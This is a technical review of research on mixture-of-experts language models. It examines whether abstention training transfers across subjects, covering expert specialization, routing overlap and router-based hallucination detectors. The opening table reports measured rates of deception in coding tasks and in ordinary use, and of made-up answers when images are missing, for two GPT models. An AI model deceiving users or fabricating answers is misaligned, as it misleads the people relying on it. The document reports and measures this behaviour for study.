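| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
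| Deception in coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Deception in ordinary use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

A strict format means an instruction such as "Only output an integer", which leaves no room to say that the image is missing. For GPT-5.2, that instruction raised the share of made-up answers by about 35 percentage points with the subject unchanged. If legal questions tend to ask for a section number and medical ones for an explanation, a difference in format could be mistaken for a difference between subjects. The new model also became more honest in ordinary use but less honest when images were missing, and a single score for how readily a model admits ignorance would hide both changes.

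### Comparing dense and sparse models

Reporting the first Omniscience results, Jackson and colleagues single out Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, as more reliable than Kimi K2 Thinking, and they criticise gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2 for high hallucination rates. The three models that fare worse are all sparse, but they are also all reasoning models, and Llama 3.1 405B is not. Reasoning training reduced abstention in both of the dense pairs that Kirichenko and colleagues examined, so it could explain the dense model's advantage even if routing has no effect. The four models also come from different companies, which used different data.

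Most of these alternatives could be removed by comparing two models that have the same training text and fine-tuning examples and differ only in whether their feed-forward layers contain experts. Both would probably abstain more readily in some subjects than in others, because their training data would have the same gaps. If abstention at equal confidence varied more between subjects in the model with experts, the experts or the routing would be the likely cause, but if it varied equally in both models, the data would be a better explanation.

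Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made the closest published comparison of this kind in *MoE-RBench*, using small models that are now old. They fine-tuned each model on the same set of roughly 50,000 general instructions, then tested recall on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and truthfulness on TruthfulQA, where the wrong options include common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the dense model's score first.

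| Dense model | Sparse model | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | MoLM-350M-K2 | 1.8 / 3.7 | 23.4 / 21.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | MoLM-700M-K4 | 3.0 / 5.5 | 22.2 / 22.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | MoLM-700M-K2 | 3.0 / 7.0 | 22.2 / 20.3 |
| OpenLlama-3B | LlamaMoE-3B-K2 | 16.1 / 17.1 | 23.1 / 25.1 |
| OpenLlama-3B | LlamaMoE-3.5B-K2 | 16.1 / 19.3 | 23.1 / 23.1 |
| OpenLlama-3B | LlamaMoE-3.5B-K4 | 16.1 / 19.9 | 23.1 / 24.2 |

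Every sparse model recalled more facts than its dense counterpart, but some scored higher on TruthfulQA and others scored lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the better recall to the sparse models' larger total size, and suggest that the extra parameters may also strengthen false beliefs. Such beliefs would lower a TruthfulQA score without making the model dishonest.

The pairs are only loosely matched. Pythia-1.4B has twice as many active parameters as the MoLM models beside it, and LlamaMoE is a split-up version of Llama 2 7B, so OpenLlama-3B is not its true dense counterpart. Neither test gave the models credit for abstaining. Judging by the recall results, even a future pair with equal active parameters would be hard to compare, because the sparse model would probably know more, and subjects A and B showed that this alone can change a model's hallucination rate.

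The original Omniscience leaderboard may contain a more recent pair of dense and sparse models, G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B, which had hallucination rates of 12% and 13%. By the usual naming convention, the first would be a dense model with 3 billion parameters, and the second a sparse model from the same family that uses 5 billion of its 39 billion parameters for each token. If so, adding experts barely changed how often the model guessed overall. Splitting both rates by domain, and then by confidence, would show whether the sparse model guesses more than the dense one in some subjects.

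## How far different subjects use different experts

The route-bound view can be true only if medical and legal questions use different experts. In an open-weight model, a researcher can check this by recording which experts the router selects for text on each subject, but error rates can't show it. Published results range from almost complete overlap to fairly clear separation. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring at different positions in the text and at different scales, from groups of experts down to single neurons inside them.

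### An older disagreement about tokens and domains

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a split in earlier work over what experts specialise in. Reports on Mixtral and OpenMoE, two early open-weight sparse models, concluded that routing depends mostly on the token and its syntactic role. Reports on DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE found experts that favoured broad domains such as coding or biology.

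The models themselves may differ in how much their experts specialize. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that Mixtral's experts show little specialization because of sparse upcycling, which starts the experts as copies of a dense model's feed-forward network. In OpenMoE, a token tended to go to the same experts whatever the surrounding text, which they attribute to too little training. By contrast, in their own test on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in everyday text and in text about coding in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

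Load balancing can also affect how far experts specialize. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon (*MoE Routing Testbed*, 2026) trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts and varied how many texts the balancing covered. When it covered one text at a time, the router had to spread a Thai article's tokens over all the experts, so none could specialize in Thai. When it covered up to 64 texts together, experts could specialize by language and still receive similar numbers of tokens. The result held in models 35 times larger.

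Falke and colleagues also built a reference router that reserved four experts for each language. It worked best when it sent only about half of the tokens, those most typical of one language, to the reserved experts and left the rest to learned routing. Sending every token to its language's reserved experts gave the worst results. Medicine and law share far more vocabulary than Thai and Hebrew do, so a good router would probably separate the two subjects less than it separates those languages.

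### Overlap between the top experts of different subjects

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report the highest overlap. They ran three sparse models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains, one combining biology and medicine and another combining business and law. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights over the questions and took the k experts with the highest averages, where k is the number the model selects per token. They compared the domains' sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

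Two random sets of 8 experts out of 64 share an average of one expert, which gives a similarity of about 1/15, or 0.07. The same calculation gives the other chance levels in the table.

| Model | Selected per token | Chance level | Lowest similarity | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

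With eight experts per set, a similarity of 0.87 means two domains share between seven and eight experts. Even Qwen3's lowest similarity corresponds to five or six shared experts. In every layer, between one and five experts ranked near the top in almost all domains, and Wang, Xu and colleagues call these a "standing committee". In one deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four such experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. OLMoE's committees received less, between 15% and 44% depending on the layer.

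However, these figures come from the last token of each prompt, which in a multiple-choice test is probably the same for every question, such as a colon after the word "Answer". The study therefore compares how the model routes one formatting mark after different questions. It leaves out words such as "warfarin" and "easement", for which medicine and law are most likely to use different experts. Its own case study supports this concern, because words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" went to the same committee experts in several domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon went to many different experts depending on context.

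Deep layers can also use similar experts for prompts on unrelated subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b a question from a difficult academic test and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. The model used nearly identical experts in its deeper layers while reading the two texts, but different ones once it began to write. They suspect that these layers are already preparing the standard opening of the model's reasoning, which is the same for every prompt. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and they did not find a comparable one in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which does not reason at length before answering.

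Wang, Xu and colleagues also checked their result on 1,000 web texts, which do not all end in the same way, but only for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They grouped these texts by language instead of subject and gave no Jaccard similarities. The committees were again small, with one to four experts, but most of the experts were different. Across the 14 layers reported for both kinds of text, the MMLU committees have 32 members in total, and only 8 of them are also on the web committee for the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. Some experts are therefore prominent in very different kinds of text, but much of the MMLU committee seems specific to the multiple-choice format or to English.

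For abstention, though, the end of the prompt may be the most important position, because the model generates the first word of its answer there. Medical training could, for example, make the experts used at that position favour "I don't know". A legal question in the same format would use nearly all of the same experts there, so the tendency could carry over even if it was stored entirely in routed experts. The overlap of 0.87 is therefore weak evidence that subjects share experts in general, but better evidence that they share them where the answer begins.

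Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. For the three layers they highlight, accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. The missing answers are unlikely to be abstention, since a damaged model may fail to produce a usable answer. They did not block other experts for comparison, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the committee matters more than other heavily used experts.

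### Whether subjects have their own groups of experts

Two subjects could have the same top experts and still rely on different ones further down the ranking. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for such experts in ten models. They first used gradients to find the tokens in a question that most affect the model's loss. They then gave each expert a score:

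score = (how often the domain uses the expert) · (share of its tokens that are domain-specific − share that are common)

To test the scores, they tripled the routing weight of the top-scoring expert for mathematics and ran each model on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%. In four of the models, boosting about 1% of the experts for each of four subjects (mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry) raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

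These gains are weaker evidence of domain experts than they appear. Do and colleagues report no test that boosted a random expert, and their results don't show whether boosting the mathematics expert also helps with biology. The largest gain was in chemistry, where gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 79.2%. But ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 79.8%, and boosting experts associated with reasoning in general raised it to 78.0%, so something other than a shortage of chemistry expertise was probably holding the model back. In gpt-oss-20b, boosting the 5 or 10 top-scoring biology experts lowered accuracy in biology from 76.4% to about 73.5%, while boosting 20 raised it to 78.7%. If the top-scoring experts were biology specialists, boosting only 5 or 10 of them should also have raised accuracy.

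A stricter test removes a group of experts and checks whether only its own subject suffers. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this on Command A+, a model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters that selects 8 of 128 experts and has one shared expert. They chose 16 experts each for mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, based on which experts each kind of text used disproportionately. They registered these groups before removing anything. To count as a module, a group had to meet two conditions:

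- removing it hurts its own area clearly more than removing 16 random experts does
- the worst damage to any other area is at most a third of the damage to its own

Only the Arabic group passed under the conservative statistical rule. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats per token, which increased perplexity (roughly the number of plausible next tokens) from 8.2 to 49. The worst side effect was a rise of 0.43 nats per token in the loss on English text. Spanish and mathematics passed under a more lenient rule that ignored sampling error, though Spanish passed by only 0.002.

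The result for mathematics depended on the measure. When Salomone and colleagues measured the loss on correct solutions, removing the mathematics group seemed to affect almost only mathematics. Accuracy, however, fell by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points on MMLU-Pro. The samples were small, so these drops amount to about 4 of 25 questions in mathematics and 9 of 80 on MMLU-Pro. The two measures could differ because answering mathematics and general questions requires some of the same reasoning, while writing out a known solution does not.

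The test may also understate the separation. Salomone and colleagues removed the chosen experts from every layer, and they identify the two experts shared by Spanish and Arabic only as numbers 30 and 86. This suggests that each group consists of the same 16 expert numbers in all 32 layers. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next, so groups chosen separately for each layer might have been more selective. Salomone and colleagues did not test medicine or law.

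They also found that removing up to 32 of the most widely used experts lowered Command A+'s MMLU-Pro score by only about 11 points, whereas blocking a handful of committee experts in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite caused a drop of 27 points or more. The two models may differ in how well the remaining experts can compensate, but the studies also used different methods to select the experts.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard sparse model with 128 experts on a trillion tokens. For each broad subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, they kept only the experts that the subject used most in each layer. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when they kept 25% of the experts and by about 15 when they kept 12.5%. The full model scored only 42% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so these losses removed most of its advantage over guessing. If a subject such as biology had its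 own quarter of the experts, the model should still have answered biology questions well with only that quarter.

EMO has the same architecture and training data as the standard model, but during training the router had to choose experts for all the tokens in a document from a common pool. Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so related documents came to use similar pools. Keeping only 25% of EMO's experts lowered its score by about 1 point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The standard model's experts mostly specialized in features such as prepositions and punctuation, while EMO's formed groups for subjects such as mathematics and code. A sparse model can therefore have separate groups of experts for different subjects and perform about as well overall as a standard one, but standard training does not produce such groups.

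### What individual experts do

If experts don't divide the work by subject, they may divide it by task. Herbst and colleagues studied every expert in selected layers of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. For each expert, they collected the passages in which it added the longest vector to the residual stream and had a language model use them to describe the expert's role in one sentence. A second language model then used the description to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1.

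Many of the experts had narrow roles. One OLMoE expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completed chemical names after endings such as "-amine". A few had roles closer to a whole subject, including an OLMoE expert that worked mostly on patents and other legal documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, even when a task occurs in only one subject.

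They support this with a score that measures how much the tokens an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters, and in late layers the score was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because dividing categories more finely can't lower the score and usually raises it. Even a broad specialist in biology would tend to score higher with more clusters, so the individual descriptions are better evidence than the score.

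Herbst and colleagues also compare sparse and dense models, which few studies do. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts from the activity of a few neurons. In sparse models a single neuron was often enough, while dense models usually needed more, and the gap was larger for sparse models that select a smaller share of their experts. The test somewhat favours sparse models because it picks the best of many experts for each concept and uses only the tokens sent to that expert. If the gap is real, changing a few neurons may affect fewer topics in a sparse model than in a dense one, which would fit the route-bound view's prediction of less transfer in sparse models.

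Admitting ignorance also occurs in every subject, so these narrow roles make it more plausible that a single "I don't know" expert could serve both medicine and law.

### Separation inside the experts

Each expert has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and two subjects that use the same expert may still use different neurons in it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured this in six sparse models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When a token passes through an expert, neuron i adds this vector to the layer's output:

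contribution = g · a_i · w_i

Here g is the expert's gate, a_i is the neuron's activation and w_i is its column of output weights. Zhou and colleagues summed the squared length of this vector over all the tokens in a set of texts and took the square root as the neuron's importance. They did this for nine groups of texts covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. They split each group in half to compare each domain with itself as well as with the others.

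| Neurons chosen per layer | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 51–68% | 8–13% | 1% |
| Top 6.25% | 58–74% | 15–24% | 6.25% |

The ranges cover the six models. The percentages give the share of one set that is also in the other, so they are higher than Jaccard similarities. The committee study's Jaccard similarity of 0.87 would be about 93% on this scale.

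Routing explains only part of this separation. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much the neurons used by two halves of a domain's texts would overlap if the same number were chosen at random from each expert. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher, so texts in a domain share particular neurons as well as particular experts.

The neurons are still unevenly distributed among experts. Of the top 6.25% of neurons for a domain, between 28% and 40% were important to that domain alone. Most of these were in just 13% to 23% of the experts, which also held neurons for other domains. The router sent these experts a larger share of their own domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens, but the difference varied a lot between models, from 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B to 14 in OLMoE and only 4 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

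The format of a question matters too. Zhou and colleagues found that the top neurons for multiple-choice and free-form texts of the same kind overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% within a single format. A developer who trains abstention on multiple-choice medical questions and tests it on open-ended legal ones would be changing both the subject and the format.

These overlaps bear on training because the gradient for a neuron's output weights has the same factors as its contribution:

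∂loss/∂w_i = g · a_i · ∂loss/∂h′

Medical examples therefore produce only a small gradient for those weights when the neuron is not very active on medical text. Training on medical abstention should mostly change neurons that are highly active on medical text, and most of those are much less active on text from another domain. AdamW weakens this effect, as it does for gates.

Post-training, which turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, probably leaves this map of neurons mostly intact. Zhou and colleagues compared neuron rankings between successive saved versions of a model. The rank correlation was only 0.34 (1 would mean an unchanged order) between the first and last versions from OLMoE's pre-training, the long initial training on general text. In post-training, the median correlation between successive versions was above 0.99. The biggest post-training change came in the first step,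 supervised fine-tuning on example responses, which is also how developers often teach abstention. The correlations for that step were 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model.

Behaviour can change even when the rankings are stable, because a neuron can keep its rank while its output weights come to favour different words. The result suggests that abstention training mostly adjusts neurons a subject already uses rather than recruiting new ones. It doesn't establish whether fine-tuning also changes which experts the router selects.

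### Two explanations for the conflicting results

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal vectors. Because the router is a linear map, which can be written as a matrix P, the scores of two tokens can't differ by more than the distance between their vectors allows:

|P·h_A − P·h_B| ≤ ‖P‖ · |h_A − h_B|

Here ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix P can stretch any vector. The paper also proves a tighter version that uses only the directions in which the vectors vary most. Similar vectors therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts, but P can also map very different vectors to similar scores. Measurements on five models showed both patterns.

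This accounts for both older views. In early layers, a token's vector depends mostly on the token itself, so routing seems to follow tokens. In later layers, the vector also reflects the context, so texts on different subjects tend to use different experts. But subject is only one influence on the vectors. When three sparse models processed solutions written by two different language models, the two writers' solutions to the same competition problem shared only about 60% of their main experts, no more than one writer's solutions to different problems did. Differences in how the two models wrote affected routing about as much as the choice of problem did.

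The geometric account also complicates the earlier tests for separating the route-bound and shared-disposition views. In the toy model of transfer, the similarity ρ between two questions' vectors and the overlap between their experts were separate quantities, but in a real model, questions with less similar vectors will tend to share fewer experts. If abstention carries over poorly to legal questions that share few experts with the medical ones, this may be because the shared parts of the model also represent those questions differently. A fair test would compare legal questions whose vectors are equally similar to the medical ones but whose routes differ. Such questions should exist because dissimilar vectors can lead to either similar or different experts.

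*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes that each expert serves many narrow, largely unrelated topics. A layer handles far more topics than it has experts, so each expert must take several. Grouping unrelated topics may be efficient because they rarely occur together and so interfere less. Load balancing over small batches would also encourage this grouping.

To test this, they broke the models' internal vectors down into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For every expert in a layer, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it and sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject should have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into 16.6 clusters on average. The experts averaged 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, closer to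 the random figure than to one.

Herbst and colleagues based their one-sentence descriptions of OLMoE's experts on the passages in which each expert contributed most, while Lasy and colleagues asked what predicts an expert's selection in general. The two findings seem to conflict, but they may both be right, since an expert could close LaTeX brackets where it contributes most and do several unrelated things elsewhere. Lasy and colleagues' account also fits the neuron-level results, in which most of the experts that a domain favours also hold neurons for other domains.

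If experts serve scattered topics, a habit stored in them would spread unevenly. Medical training might change an expert that also serves maritime law and Java error messages. The model could then say "I don't know" more often about shipping contracts but not about divorce. An average over all legal questions would hide this, so a test of transfer should report results by topic as well as by subject.

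### How much separation the route-bound view can count on

Subjects differ somewhat in which whole experts they use on the words of a question, but very little at the final token of the prompt, where the answer begins. For the words of a question, the better estimate of this difference is the routing preference that Zhou and colleagues measured, which ranged from 4 to 26 percentage points. A habit that training stored in the experts used at the final token should mostly carry over to any subject with the same question format.

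Evidence from groups of experts in standard models supports the route-bound view even less. These models need more than a quarter of the experts in each layer to stay accurate on a subject, and the only clear module in Command A+ corresponds to a language rather than a subject.

As a very rough guide, the middle of the range for neuron overlap between domains is about 20%, against 66% within a domain. If training changed only the neurons inside routed experts to favour abstention, and each neuron counted equally, a question from another domain would get about 30% of the benefit that a new question from the trained domain gets. If training also changed the shared parts of the model, and these contributed as much as the experts, the figure would be about 65%. Both estimates ignore differences in how the residual stream represents the two subjects. They may also be too low for medicine and law,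 which are more similar to each other than medicine is to code or Chinese.

Routing isn't the only possible cause of this separation between neurons. Two subjects can use different neurons within the same expert, and the same could happen within a dense model's single feed-forward network. Poor transfer is therefore evidence for the route-bound view only if a dense model trained on the same examples transfers better.

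The route-bound view is most likely to hold where different kinds of questions use separate experts, so those cases would test it best. A researcher could train Command A+ to abstain on English questions and test it on Arabic ones. A researcher could also train EMO to abstain in medicine and test it in law, then repeat the experiment on the standard model that Wang, Bhagia and Min released alongside it. That model has the same architecture and pre-training data as EMO, so if abstention transferred equally well in both, separate groups of experts probably do not prevent transfer.

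## What the router reveals about ignorance

A model that learned to say "I don't know" on medical questions can do the same in law only if something inside it differs between the legal questions it can answer and those it can't. The router is one place to look, because it might divide a token among the experts in an unusual way when the question is about an obscure case. Several studies have found signs in or near the router that an answer is wrong, but the evidence that models act on these signs is much weaker.

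Researchers usually grade such a sign by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless sign has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. A value below 0.5 means that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

### InnerExpert and its six routing signals

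Fonseca and colleagues built InnerExpert, a detector that records a sparse model's internal signals as the model writes an answer and estimates, token by token, whether the text is made up. Two of the eight signals summarise the hidden vectors and the attention pattern, and are available in any transformer. The other six come from the MoE layers.

The simplest is router entropy, which measures how evenly the router spreads its weight:

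entropy = −Σ g_i(h) · log g_i(h), summed over all experts i

The toy layer's gates of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 have an entropy of about 0.95. Four equal gates would give the maximum of 1.39, and a single gate of 1 would give 0. Fonseca and colleagues expected high entropy where the model's knowledge may be insufficient.

Another signal measures disagreement between the selected experts:

similarity = Σ g_i(h) · g_j(h) · cos(E_i(h), E_j(h)), summed over all pairs of selected experts i and j

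A low value should mean that the experts push the residual stream in different directions, much as separately trained models give different answers on an unfamiliar case. But the sum also pairs each expert with itself, where the cosine is always 1, so the value also depends on the gates. For example, if two experts have unrelated outputs (cosine 0), gates of 0.64 and 0.24 give a similarity of 0.47, while two gates of 0.44 give 0.39, even though the directions of the outputs differ equally in both cases.

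The remaining four signals build up over the answer. One measures how varied each selected expert's outputs have been, and another records each expert's share of the routing weight so far. The last two, Gini impurity and the effective number of experts, summarise how evenly those shares are spread. Within a single layer they carry the same information, because Gini impurity equals one minus the reciprocal of the effective number.

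Fonseca and colleagues trained the detector on 2024 and 2025 questions from RealtimeQA, a stream of questions about current events. OLMoE and Gemma 4 26B, a Google model with 128 routed experts and one shared expert, answered each question once unaided and once with a passage of evidence. A language model then marked the unsupported parts of each answer. The team tested the detector on RealtimeQA questions from the first half of 2026 and on samples from SQuAD, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and FreshQA. The XGBoost version of the detector, which combines many small decision trees, had the highest average AUROC on both models.

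| Signal or detector | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Entropy of expert usage | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Hidden-vector score, available in any transformer | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| HaluNet, which uses no routing signals | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert with XGBoost | 0.882 | 0.912 |

No single routing signal works reliably on both models. Router entropy is barely better than chance on OLMoE. On Gemma, wrong answers tended to come with lower entropy, meaning more concentrated routing, so abstaining when entropy is high would mostly withhold correct answers. Expert similarity also reverses direction between the two models.

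### What the detector may have learned

The combined scores look strong, but they don't show how much the routing signals contribute. Fonseca and colleagues don't report results for InnerExpert without these signals. The closest comparison is their rebuilt version of HaluNet, an earlier design that uses output probabilities and hidden vectors. InnerExpert beats it by 0.03 on OLMoE and 0.01 on Gemma. HaluNet is also a different kind of classifier, so even these small gaps may not come from routing.

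More seriously, the tests mix answers written with and without evidence. In the training data, Gemma hallucinated in 85% of its answers without evidence and 13% of those with it. OLMoE hallucinated in 99.7% and 66%, respectively. A detector that used only the presence of evidence in the prompt would therefore have had an AUROC of about 0.86 on Gemma's training answers and 0.80 on OLMoE's. According to the paper's dataset statistics, half of the answers in every test set were also written with evidence, although its method description mentions evidence for only two of the sets.

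InnerExpert records signals only from the answer, but giving the model evidence changes the answer's form as well as its accuracy. In one published example, Gemma named the winner of a darts final in two words when it had the evidence and wrote two mistaken sentences when it didn't. A longer answer gives the router more chances to use different experts, so the usage signals may partly measure length.

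A fairer test would use only unaided answers, where the model must rely on what it learned in training. OLMoE's results don't allow this test, because only 6 of the 2,318 unaided answers used to train its detector were right. The detector therefore had almost no examples from which to learn the difference between facts the model remembers and facts it doesn't. Gemma had 338 correct unaided answers, enough for a rough test, but the published scores don't separate unaided answers from the rest.

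The results also give little evidence about transfer between subjects, because the five test sets differ mainly in the style and source of their questions, and none compares medicine with law. They do show that the cut-off between answering and abstaining can fail on new questions even when the ranking stays good, which is an obstacle to transfer. On Gemma, the XGBoost version had an F1 of 0.80 on new RealtimeQA questions but only 0.41 to 0.64 on the other four sets, although its AUROC stayed above 0.84 on all of them. A version that used a small neural network kept its F1 between 0.78 and 0.89. If fine-tuning taught a model to abstain above some internal level of doubt, that level could likewise be wrong for a new subject, even if the model's doubt still ranked the questions well.

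### Unfamiliar subjects and missing facts

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) comes closer to comparing subjects. It tests whether router signals can distinguish questions in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from questions in other sets. The entropy of an ordinary router's expert selection separated OpenBookQA questions from law questions and from medical questions with an AUROC of 0.68 in each case. For two sets of school science questions, which are closer to OpenBookQA, the scores were 0.61 and 0.63.

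So an ordinary router responds weakly to a change of subject, and about equally to law and medicine. This signal would be a poor guide to when a model should abstain, because it shows that a subject is unusual, not whether the model knows the answer. A model may know a lot about law and still route legal questions unusually. If training on one subject tied "I don't know" to this signal, the model might abstain too often in every other subject, even on questions it could answer.

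Changing the router's design strengthens the signal. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, replace the router's fixed scores with a probability distribution over scores. A small added network predicts how far each score might vary and which scores vary together. The model draws several sets of scores, averages the resulting weights and selects the top k experts. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, which tests routers of this kind, the predicted variance separated law and medicine from elementary science with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.84. Li and Wicker report that their method cut calibration error by up to 94% in three families of sparse models and added less than 1% to the computation. Because these routers needed extra training, the results don't show that standard models already carry this signal.

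### Counterfactual Routing and "dormant" experts

In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the router is a cause of ignorance. In their account, routers learn to favour experts that handle common patterns, because common tokens dominate the training text and load balancing encourages even use. Experts that hold rare facts then get low scores on the tokens that need them, so the model makes something up even though it has stored the fact. The researchers call these experts dormant and propose Counterfactual Routing, a method that makes the model use them without further training.

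The method begins with 1,000 tokens of web text. The tenth of the tokens that the model predicts worst are labelled hard, and the tenth it predicts best are labelled easy. It then proceeds as follows:

1. For each layer, scale up the output by 10% and divide the resulting rise in loss on hard tokens by the rise on easy tokens. Layers with a high ratio count as rich in knowledge.
2. For each expert, take the hard tokens on which the router selected it, remove it, share its weight among the others and record the average rise in loss. This is the expert's impact.
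3. When the model is in use, give more experts to layers with a high ratio and fewer to the rest, keeping the total constant.
4. Within each layer, select the experts with the highest values of g_i(h) + 0.1 · impact_i, with impact rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Across six measures of factual accuracy, the average score rose by 1.9 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5.5 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.9 in gpt-oss-20b, a mean gain of 3.1 points across the three models.

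The impact measure provides little evidence of dormant experts. It covers only tokens on which the router had already selected the expert, so a high value means that the expert was useful when chosen, as one would expect if the router works well. To show that an expert is dormant, Hu and colleagues would have to add it on tokens where the router had not selected it and find that the loss falls. The estimates are also rough. With 100 hard tokens and 8 of 128 experts selected for each, the impact of an expert in Qwen3 is estimated from about six tokens on average.

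The bonus is also the same for every input. In Qwen3 the average gate is 1/128, or about 0.008, and the eighth-highest gate can never exceed 0.125. A bonus of up to 0.1 is therefore large enough to bring the favoured experts into use on most tokens, whatever the topic. This is closer to permanently adding to the experts that are used widely than to finding the one expert that holds a rare fact.

The gains fit this reading. Much of the average gain comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite's score for written answers on TruthfulQA, which rose from 29 to 46. TruthfulQA tests misconceptions such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Hu and colleagues tuned the strength of the bonus on part of this benchmark. On the three measures from other benchmarks, the average gain across the models is about 1.5 points. On TriviaQA, the most direct test of recall, DeepSeek-V2-Lite got slightly worse. Scores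 in the four subject groups of MMLU, which also relies heavily on knowledge, changed by between −1.1 and +0.4 points.

Better use of compute doesn't explain the gains well either. In Qwen3, moving experts between layers without the bonus raised the average by only 0.4 points, while the bonus alone raised it by 1.3. Counterfactual Routing also beat a version of Qwen3 that used 12 experts per token in every layer, with only two thirds as many experts. Which experts are used therefore matters more than how many there are or how they are divided between layers. However, the study didn't test giving the same bonus to other experts, such as random ones or those that matter most on easy tokens, so the improvement could come from a general change in how the model answers, perhaps towards rejecting popular claims.

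### Experts that a fact needs

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for the experts behind individual facts by asking Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air the same questions in 12 to 42 languages. For each question, they picked out experts that the router used more in the languages where the model was right than in those where it was wrong. They excluded experts that the router used heavily for many questions.

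They then switched off these experts, about 20 of roughly 6,000, and asked the questions again. Qwen3 got 36% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, and GLM got 48% wrong. Switching off the experts found for a different question caused errors on only about 7%, and switching off random experts caused errors on 4 to 5%. Some facts therefore depend on a small set of experts, and routing differs between recalling a fact and missing it.

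But when Bandarkar and colleagues briefly tried the reverse, raising the router's scores for those experts in every language, the models did not improve. The researchers suggest that the experts need information from earlier layers that is missing when recall fails. If so, the unusual routing is a symptom of ignorance, and correcting it doesn't supply the fact. This counts against the idea of dormant experts more directly than anything in the study that proposed it.

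The same experiment also suggests a limit to using routing as a signal of a model's ignorance, because most of the experts found for a question were specific to that question. A missing expert may be a sign that the model has failed to recall a particular species or treaty, but a different expert would be missing for the next question, so fine-tuning has no single pattern to connect to "I don't know". Not every fact has its own expert, either. When *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traced simple facts such as capital cities, one expert in a late layer of Qwen3 contributed repeatedly, but in Mixtral only the selected experts as a group had a clear effect.

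### Better routes at uncertain tokens

Yoon and colleagues found that the router hardly ever picks the best of 33 routes at uncertain tokens, which seems to support the idea of misrouted knowledge. The gap between the chosen route and the best one was about as large on difficult science questions as in mathematics, and it ranged from 12 to 25 points in three other sparse models. At confident tokens, which make up 79% of the total, the gap was 0.2 points.

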